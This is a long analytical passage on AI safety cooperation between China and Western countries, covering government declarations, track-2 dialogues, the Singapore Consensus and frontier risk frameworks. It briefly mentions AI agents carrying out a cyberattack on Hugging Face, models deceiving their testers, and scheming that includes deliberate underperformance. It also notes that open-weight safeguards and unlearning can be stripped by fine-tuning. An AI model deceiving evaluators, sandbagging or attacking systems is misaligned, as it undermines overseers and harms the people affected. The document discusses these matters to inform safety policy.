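France and China issued a ten-point joint declaration on AI on 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit. Eight days later, American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva but issued no joint text. The French and Chinese presidents agreed to promote "secure, reliable, and trustworthy AI", according to Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024). Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports a pledge to take effective measures against AI's potential and actual risks.

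Zeng Yi, who helped to draft the declaration, said it showed that the two sides agreed "at a fundamental level" on ethics, safety, security and governance, according to Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance*. Such agreement is easier to reach than agreement on a test or a limit, and it gives neither government much to hold the other to. When President Macron visited China in December 2025, he and Xi still cited the declaration as one basis for further work on global governance, in a joint statement published by China's Foreign Ministry (2025).

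Britain and China began official talks on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2025) names the chairs as Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office. China also brought officials from its economic planning agency, its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. The two sides supported further exchanges and agreed to coordinate on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, and on help for developing countries. The Chinese readout does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. In *AI Safety in China #21*, Concordia AI (2025) thought Britain might have raised such risks but could not confirm it because the British government had not published a readout.

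In Geneva, the Chinese delegation had protested about American restrictions, but the readout of the British meeting contains no similar complaint. China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, had made a milder version of the complaint a few days earlier, when he said that some people in Britain risked "overstretching the concept of national security". The talks still went ahead.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has had a second meeting, the first step of the yardstick. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reports a round on 20 May 2026, exactly a year after the first, with the same chairs and departments. No second source confirms it, so this may be a misdated account of the 2025 meeting. However, MLex places it on a Wednesday, which fits 2026, and gives Jones a different job title. Two weeks later the two foreign ministers met in Beijing. The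 Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026) mentions AI only in the British minister's list of fields for cooperation, between energy and climate change.

### The Paris summit and the launch of CnAISDA

China signed the final declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined. China Daily (2025) reported that leaders and senior representatives from more than 30 countries signed it. Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain, which had brought China into the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier, objected that the text was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security.

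Chinese experts launched CnAISDA at a side event at the summit and presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, trace the idea to Bletchley, where Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and the foreign institutes gave them a model to copy and a reason to want a Chinese counterpart. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute in response to comments by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the national institute, and the government formed a coalition rather than choose between them.

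The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, all of which *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had recommended to foreign partners. Tsinghua provides the address and telephone number, as well as many of the best-known experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. A more surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and provides services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development interests.

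CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and it also advises the government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the launch, wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department provided it. In June 2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, budget or research team of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by contrast, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. A foreign government can use CnAISDA to learn what well-connected Chinese experts think, and can expect some Chinese officials to hear its reply. But nothing on the public record suggests that CnAISDA can make commitments on behalf of a ministry or an AI developer.

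The goals in the group's founding document are ambitious given the group's resources. The document calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

Because CnAISDA is a coalition, foreign partners can reach policy scholars, a ministry think tank and laboratories that already test models through one contact. They can also work with a single member, as Singapore did with the Beijing Academy on finding weaknesses in models. But the members remain independent, so CnAISDA probably can't make one of them share its results or adopt a new test.

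The Beijing Academy is on the US Entity List, so an American institute might need a licence to give it unpublished software. The US rules also apply to controlled American software that is already abroad, so a British partner could also need a licence to share it.

### The network of safety institutes

China does not belong to the main international group of AI safety institutes, which Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States founded in November 2024. CnAISDA did not exist then, so its initial absence needs no political explanation, but the group still had only the same ten members a year later.

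In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sharper focus on the science of testing and says that Britain became the coordinator. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, included the aim to "counter authoritarian influence" in its account of the San Diego meeting. That makes an early invitation to Beijing unlikely, even though a network about measurement might seem easier for China to join than one about safety policy.

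Chinese evaluators had no say in writing the network's guidance, but they can still follow it. After a later meeting in Seoul, the network put the guidance online with UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government brought researchers together on 26 April 2025, ten weeks after the Paris AI summit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all sent people. Max Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

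*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. They speak for themselves and not for their employers, and the document has no signatories. A planning committee of eight, including Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's institute. All the participants could comment, in writing and in person, and the committee revised the text over several rounds.

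The contributors agreed on three areas of research. Risk assessment covers testing what a model can do, forecasting its effects, and finding ways for outside auditors to examine it without being able to steal it. Development covers specifying the desired behaviour, building a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it goes wrong.

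Within these areas, the document identifies work that competitors could share without losing much, such as risk thresholds and some verification methods. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information. For example, a country that discovered a new way for criminals to misuse models might want to warn the others. Tegmark and colleagues add that methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. They also exclude policy research and note that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The consensus is therefore about what to study, and someone who thinks that loss of control is unlikely could accept most of it.

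Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026, three days after Trump left Beijing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the result.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee | 8 people, 2 from Chinese institutions | 14 people, 5 from Chinese institutions |
| Chinese companies with staff among the contributors | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
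| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same, plus society's resilience to misuse and accidents |

The addition of Chinese companies matters more than the two extra countries, because companies decide which tests a model goes through before release. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, yet one of its staff contributed to the same public document as people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. No one from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, which make some of China's strongest models, is listed as a contributor.

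The text also became more specific about open-source models, which had divided Chinese and Western experts. In February 2025 Fu Ying had defended them against Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. The 2026 document, from a committee that included Bengio, Yao and Xue, accepts that open-weight models benefit research but warns that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. It proposes that developers retrain a model for harm, as an attacker would, before they release it. Since many leading open-weight models are Chinese, this recommendation would burden Chinese developers more than most of the earlier recommendations would. There is no evidence yet that any Chinese developer has adopted it because of the Singapore meetings.

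Casper and Mindermann also call for research on hardware that would let companies or even states prove that they are keeping a promise without revealing secrets. This hardware could help with the fourth step of the yardstick, outside checking, which none of these efforts has reached.

### Results beside Washington's

European governments obtained joint texts on AI earlier than the United States did, but the American texts are more specific. The Bletchley and French declarations commit China to general aims, while the Lima statement covers one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, and the Washington agreement covers one project, building the incident channel. The Singapore process has clearly passed the first two steps, with a second meeting and two agreed texts, though scientists wrote the texts and they do not bind any government.

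Bletchley is the strongest candidate for the third step, a change in what an institution does, because it helped inspire the creation of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly to have a place in global discussions. CnAISDA has changed who speaks for China abroad, but there is little sign so far that it has changed how Chinese developers test their models. The voluntary commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 may have affected developers more.

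A neutral host could keep American and Chinese researchers talking when the US government would not. In 2025, while senior American officials dismissed AI safety, researchers from American companies and Chinese state laboratories edited the same document in Singapore. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay from 2026, argues that research cooperation grew while policy cooperation broke down. But neither list of Singapore contributors includes anyone from CAISI or its predecessor, although British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office all had staff there. The United Nations can bring in more governments. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, was open to all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. However, the Trump administration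 rejects the leading role on AI that China wants for the UN.

Britain and France did not win more detailed commitments from China than the United States did, which suggests that chip export controls were not what held back the official talks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Netherlands, Britain and France have controls of their own, and because China may have had less to gain from detailed talks with countries that build few of the leading models.

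## Unofficial dialogues and what came of them

American and Chinese experts discussed the dangers of military AI long before their governments did. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their talks in October 2019, three years before the first chip rule. Scientists from China and the West started a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in October 2023. Both series have continued under the second Trump administration.

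The meetings are private, so outsiders have to rely on what participants said afterwards and on the texts they chose to publish. Most participants would like the talks to look worthwhile.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The fullest account of how the talks work is Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion among participants. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings proposed the dialogue after a conference session on AI in July 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped set it up at Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race in which each country built AI weapons because it saw the other building them, and neither could explain its intentions. They started with two countries because rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had also begun between two superpowers.

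Two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the work. The teams meet in neutral countries and met online during the pandemic. They had held nine rounds by February 2024 and fourteen by February 2026, when more than 40 people gathered in Munich, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026). The meetings therefore became slightly more frequent while Washington was tightening and then loosening its chip rules. But Xiao said in January 2025 that each new batch of sanctions made the talks harder, and a count of rounds can't show whether people spoke less freely.

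The organisers agreed at the start to keep the talks quiet, and published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thought that dinners and side conversations did much to build trust. He also valued the memos that each team sent the other before the early rounds, above all those on how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that Chinese engineers don't understand these failures, they will expect China to deploy unsafe weapons quickly and will be tempted to cut corners themselves. A written Chinese account of the same failures gives them less reason to do either.

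War games helped people address subjects they found awkward to discuss directly. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the games, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, and deliberately left unclear whose weapon it was. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She said the games also exposed disagreements, because each side's choice of scenario revealed what it feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone kept insisting on human control.

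### One term, two definitions

The teams found early on that they meant different things by basic terms. They decided to write two glossaries, one American and one Chinese, and publish them side by side. The first parts appeared in August 2024. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 AI risk terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

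The American team added the term "loss of control" in January 2026. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives the American definition, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) gives the Chinese one.

| | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Basic meaning | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | The system does not run according to the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
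| Causes or forms listed | Misalignment (the system pursues aims its makers did not intend), deception, self-improvement, self-replication | An AI agent's behaviour departs from its set course, with unpredictable physical results; extremists gain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons |

If a terrorist asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and it explains, the Chinese list treats this as a loss of control, because dangerous knowledge has escaped the controls on weapons. Most American specialists would call it misuse, since the chatbot did what its user wanted. If the two governments promised to tell each other about every "loss of control", they could disagree in good faith about whether this case counted.

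The glossaries don't resolve such disagreements, but they reveal them before anyone signs a commitment. They also show how narrow some commitments could be. The American glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) repeats China's official position that an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has at least five features, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. A ban on "unacceptable" weapons would therefore exclude many that meet the American definition.

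### Terrorists and criminals

The dialogue's 2026 work concerns non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs, who might use AI for attacks. Kyle Chan of Brookings opened a published exchange between members of the two delegations. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, he proposed common safety guidelines for models, so that criminals could not switch to whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards. He also wanted the governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up emergency lines in case a third party made its attack look like the work of one of them.

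The Chinese replies supported cooperation but differed over its form. Qi Haotian recommended small steps, such as each country separately adopting safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and warned against broad restrictions that would hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng doubted that the two countries could do enough alone, because AI is cheap, easy to copy and already widespread. He wanted them to take any understanding to the United Nations. CISS published a Chinese-language collection on the same subject in March. In it, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its impact on international security"; Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines routes to misuse and possible responses at home and abroad.

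Two months later Bessent said the main purpose of official talks was to deal with non-state actors, and in September the presidents agreed on an incident channel. Both resemble Chan's earlier proposals, but this is weak evidence that officials took the ideas from this dialogue, because worry about terrorists was common in Washington by then and hotlines are a standard arms control proposal.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

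The Brookings talks mainly involve security specialists, whereas computer scientists dominate the International Dialogues. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, convenes the dialogues. According to China Focus, they have met at Ditchley Park in England, then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and, most recently, London. Regular signatories of their statements include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who work on policy, have also signed, and all of them sign as individuals.

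At Ditchley Park the signatories asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and governments to require the registration of powerful models. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines. No AI system, they wrote, should:

- copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- act to gain undue power or influence;
- greatly increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
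- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm;
- regularly mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

Getting leading scientists from both countries to sign a list this specific was a considerable achievement. Four months earlier, the governments at Bletchley had agreed only that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. But the Beijing text does not define its most important words. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they appeared to approach or cross the line on cyberattacks. Whether they crossed it depends on how much damage is "serious", and the text gives no figure and names nobody to decide.

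Later statements dealt more with enforcement. In Venice, in September 2024, the signatories called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, on developers to show that their models were safe before crossing agreed thresholds, and on funders to support research on how to check such claims. In Shanghai, in July 2025, the signatories discussed evidence that models can deceive the people testing them. They wanted developers to provide safety assurances before releasing a model, and governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

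The series has clearly reached the second of the yardstick's four steps, an agreed text. The Venice and Shanghai signatories also asked for outside checking, which the fourth step requires, but no government has set up a system for it because of their statements.

Many of the same people return from session to session, so the five sessions don't amount to five separate agreements between China and the West. Yao, Xue and Bengio also sat on the committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and Yao and Xue are among the best-known experts in CnAISDA. China Focus treats this overlap as a strength because the scientists who attend also advise their governments. Colleagues who know each other can agree on a text faster than strangers, but it is harder to tell how widely people outside the group share their views.

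### Two dialogues with wider agendas

Most of these dialogues try to avoid trade disputes, but the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit in New York, and the China-U.S. Green Fund discuss them directly in a yearly dialogue on the digital economy. The eighth round took place in Beijing in late October 2025, with eight American and sixteen Chinese participants. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the American side. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

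The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) records the participants' recommendations. On chips, they proposed replacing broad restrictions with permits for uses that don't affect national security, forming a joint technical group to clarify the licensing criteria, and creating a process for taking companies off control lists. On safety, they called for evaluation methods that work across both countries' systems, since they thought uniform standards unrealistic in the near term. They also proposed that neither country attack the other's AI data centres, and that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a separate dialogue on loss of control, free of "bilateral pressures".

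Neither delegation list names anyone from a leading AI developer, so the people who would have to attend that dialogue had no part in proposing it. Even so, the text shows that a group can discuss chip controls at length and still agree on safety measures. Former officials, academics and business people can do this more easily than governments, because they don't have to give anything up.

The Asia Society's meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026 was a Track 1.5 event attended by Chinese government agencies and local authorities. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), summarising a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, describes it as the third since 2023 and lists AI on the agenda alongside trade and political trust. No outcome text is public, so this series has reached only the first step, which is meeting again.

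### Did the talks prepare Geneva and the nuclear statement?

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue connect it with Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team and was the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, said that the experts had already agreed on this aim and were proud that the presidents endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, went further and traced the progress to the glossary. Among outsiders, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the official talks in Geneva, and a commentary in China-US Focus says much the same about unofficial dialogues in general. None of them cites a document in which an official credits the unofficial dialogues.

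Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* is the best evidence in favour of the unofficial dialogues. Published in April 2024, before the Geneva talks and seven months before the nuclear statement, it reports that both teams already believed humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This proves that Chinese and American experts had reached the position before their presidents announced it, but not that the presidents got it from them.

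The American government had held the position since 2022. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, it put a similar commitment into a proposed international declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it by November so that it would not stop other countries from signing. Before Biden met Xi that month, an expert said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command. This leaves the question of why China agreed in 2024 to something it had not accepted in 2023.

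Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, credits official persistence. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he explains that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that China had to accept some distance from Moscow because Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. He says the negotiation took more than a year. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) also attributes the result to a year of "grinding diplomacy". Sullivan, who has his own reasons to stress the work of officials, calls unofficial talks valuable but doesn't mention them as a cause.

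The dialogue may still have helped in Beijing. Chinese experts could plausibly have told officials that the Americans were serious, or that the wording contained no trap, and a Chinese memo or memoir might one day confirm this. Forrest's claim about the glossary is much weaker, because the first part of the glossary appeared less than three months before the statement, and the American version has no entry on nuclear decisions.

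The Biden administration attempted official AI talks once, in Geneva. Ryan Hass, who runs the China center at Brookings and takes part in the dialogue, calls that attempt "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The experts' preparation may have made an official meeting easier to imagine, but it evidently did not get the two governments to agree on the meeting's purpose.

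Confidentiality makes such claims very hard to test. R. David Edelman, another American participant, sees deniability as an advantage of the format, because a government can borrow an idea or drop it without embarrassment. But if a government borrows an idea and never says so, outsiders cannot tell whether the dialogue influenced it or it reached the same idea independently.

Failures are even harder to find. Hass admits that participants felt they were getting nowhere in some rounds, but he doesn't say which ones or what went wrong. Even a published consensus may differ from what participants agreed at the meeting. The digital economy text is dated October 2025 but mentions American terms for selling H200 chips that Trump didn't announce until December, so somebody clearly revised it after the meeting.

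There is no reliable count of meetings. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), puts the number of unofficial discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023 at a dozen. The four series described here include at least sixteen meetings in that time, though the column may have left out meetings with wider agendas.

### Are the Chinese participants independent?

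Sceptics doubt that Chinese professors in these meetings can say what they really think. In a profile attached to its *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* ("Interim report on the China–Europe Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security"), Tsinghua CISS says it does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. It also brought scholars from the military's National Defense University to a forum on AI in January 2026, according to its *CISS Hosts Forum on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2026). Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese co-author is offering an independent judgement or a government message, and China Focus says this affects which joint projects they consider feasible.

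One reply is that the talks need people with access to officials. A scholar who works for the Foreign Ministry has a better idea of what Beijing might accept than one whom officials ignore. *China US launch AI dialogue* notes that Chinese experts' published views are not government policy but help shape the domestic debate.

Some of them also criticise their own side, within limits. In September 2026, Xiao wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the new official dialogue, leaving the United States to supply most of the ideas. She criticised Washington more harshly, blaming its sanctions and export controls for undermining the talks it wanted.

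This reply works for diplomacy but less well for science. A Chinese expert's connection to the state makes their account of what Beijing fears more informative, but it is also a reason to ask for the test data when they report that a Chinese model is safe.

### Do the Western participants have influence?

The opposite worry applies to the Americans, who may be independent but lack influence. China Focus argues that the researchers who attend these dialogues and the think tanks that shape Washington's AI policy belong to largely separate professional circles. For example, there is no channel for bringing the glossary's definitions into NIST's work. The problem worsened in 2025, when senior US officials dismissed AI safety altogether.

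Edelman answers that officials don't have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, and depend on outsiders to work out the options. People also move in and out of government. Kahl had left the Pentagon before he led the American team, and both Hass and Edelman have worked in government. By this reasoning, the dialogues build up ideas and contacts for when officials want them.

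Such a moment came in 2026, but Gewirtz, the former White House official, attributes it to alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. If he is right, the experts did not persuade the administration to talk, though they could still have influenced what it talked about. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had spent years comparing definitions, and had published two accounts of "loss of control" eight months before the presidents met in Washington. The two governments then agreed on a channel for AI "incidents" without publicly defining the word. Officials deciding which events to report could still use the teams' glossaries, and a reporting rule that cited them would be the first solid evidence that this work had changed what a government does.

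## Work on frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework describes in advance how a developer will deal with severe risks from its models. The developer names a risk, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold at which that risk becomes unacceptable. It chooses tests that show how close a model is to the threshold and commits to a response, such as delaying the release. Without that commitment, managers who saw a bad test result a week before a launch could decide to release the model anyway.

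The evaluator METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones late that year, according to *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading Western developers. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released China's first comprehensive framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later.

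### The Shanghai framework

In 2024 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law", under which the safety of AI should improve in step with its abilities. The laboratory's paper *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) added two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an unacceptable danger, and a yellow line below it gives early warning.

The framework has six stages:

1. Identification: the developer lists the ways in which its model could cause severe harm.
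2. Thresholds: it sets red and yellow lines for each danger.
3. Analysis: it tests the model during development and before release, and watches for problems afterwards.
4. Evaluation: it places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Mitigation: it adds safeguards and evaluates the model again, until the risk is acceptable.
6. Governance: it decides who is responsible for all this and how outsiders can check it.

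A green model can be released with standard precautions. A yellow one needs stronger safeguards and authorisation, and a red one calls for restrictions on release or even on further development.

The Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, its web page on the project, divides the risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents, and systemic risks that arise when institutions cannot keep up with the technology. The tests cover seven areas:

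- cyberattack
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- scheming, which includes deliberately doing badly on a test
- AI research outside human control
- self-replication
- fraud by groups of AI agents

None of the seven directly measures accidents in power grids or other critical infrastructure, although the laboratory treats accidents as one of its four main kinds of risk.

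Chinese researchers have used the framework to test models, which they could not do with a statement of principles. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied the first version to 18 models and found none in the red zone. The laboratory updated the tests in February 2026, and a 2026 paper of the same title describes 17 harder scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks.

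### Biological misuse in two frameworks

The Shanghai framework closely resembles a Western one in its treatment of biological misuse. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that one of the framework's red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Evaluators measure how close a model is to this line with question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge useful for making biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

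If a model did well enough to cross the yellow line, its developer could verify users' identities, block dangerous questions and answers, and control where customers deploy the model. If the model crossed the red line, the developer would withhold it.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* begins with scenarios in which someone causes a catastrophe. Meta considers state and non-state attackers with high or low skill and estimates how much the model would help them. The model reaches the threshold if it would contribute substantially to one of these scenarios. If Meta cannot reduce the risk, it must take the measures the framework lists.

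| | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable point | The model makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread | The model contributes substantially to a scenario that could end in catastrophe |
| Main evidence | Question sets on dangerous knowledge and laboratory skills | An estimate of how much the model helps particular kinds of attacker |
| Response | Tighter access in the yellow zone, restrictions on development or release in the red zone | A set list of measures if Meta cannot reduce the risk |
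| Who has promised to follow it | No company: it is guidance for any developer | Meta |

The thresholds are similar in substance because both depend on how much easier the model makes an attack, but the tests could still lead to different conclusions. A model might answer written questions as well as a virologist but be little help to a beginner whose cultures keep dying. Its score could put it in the Shanghai framework's yellow zone, while Meta might conclude that none of its scenarios had become much more likely. A joint study of how well such scores predict help in practice would be useful to both.

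The bigger difference is that Meta has committed to following its own process when it develops models, while the Shanghai document is advice. Outsiders can therefore accuse Meta of breaking its word if it departs from that process, but they can't say the same of a Chinese company that ignores the Shanghai document.

Western frameworks also have gaps. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. They found that the companies often did not explain how they defined risk, why they chose particular thresholds, or how test results translated into the severity and likelihood of harm. The Shanghai AI Lab uses scales of severity and likelihood, which brings it closer to the standards in this respect.

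The Western companies specified more clearly who makes decisions. At Anthropic, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive judged whether some safeguards were sufficient and shared their plans with the board. The Shanghai guide is general, so it can recommend a risk committee but cannot specify its members.

### Adapting the framework to open-weight models

Most of the yellow-zone safeguards in version 2.0 depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Many leading Chinese developers give up that control when they publish their models' weights, and they cannot tell when a user removes the safeguards.

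In November 2026, Concordia AI published a companion document with Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) goes through the six stages and replaces the measures that stop working once a model's weights are public.

The main change Tse and colleagues propose is that the developer of an open-weight model test the most dangerous version a skilled attacker could make from it. A company that keeps its weights private can test the product as customers will use it, with refusals and monitoring in place. The open-weight developer would train a copy to cause harm, as the 2026 Singapore Consensus also proposed, then measure what the copy can do and compare it with tools people can already get. If the model adds little to those tools, releasing it adds little risk.

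They also want lower thresholds for open-weight models, and propose setting them by four considerations:

- where and how people will run the model
- who might misuse it
- what it can do after an attacker has modified it
- how well society could withstand the harm

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. This makes sense as a principle, but Tse and colleagues give no formula or figures for weighing the four, so two careful evaluators could put the same model in different zones.

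For models in the yellow zone, they recommend a staged release. Selected researchers or security firms get the model first, other users get it through an API, and the developer releases the weights later, if at all. The developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which they consider one of the most durable defences, since an attacker cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Removing knowledge from a trained model is much less reliable. In one case, researchers reversed the removal by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. But filtering does not help if a user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

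Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This is debatable, because they acknowledge elsewhere that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model or make users install a correction, and both limits would matter if the model began to act against people's wishes.

### Who worked with whom

The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI co-wrote the main framework, and the eight contributors to the open-weight companion all work for Concordia AI or Z.ai. Neither document has a Western co-author, so joint drafting does not explain their resemblance to Western frameworks.

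Chinese and Western specialists have written other texts on the subject together. The clearest example is *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). Many of its 29 authors came from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, was the only one from a Chinese organisation.

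The paper sorts the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management into three types: those where scientists do not yet agree on an answer, those where AI developers' practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. It proposes no solutions, and according to a note, its authors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The paper is joint work, but on unsolved problems, and one Chinese author among 29 is weak evidence of agreement between the two countries.

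A report for the World Internet Conference, which China hosts, had more balanced leadership. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led work on a framework for severe AI risks centred on the United Nations, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Specialists in frameworks also met through the Singapore Consensus. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* does not bind developers, but its contributors include Henry Papadatos of SaferAI and Shao Jing of the Shanghai AI Lab, who have both written about managing AI risk for their own institutions.

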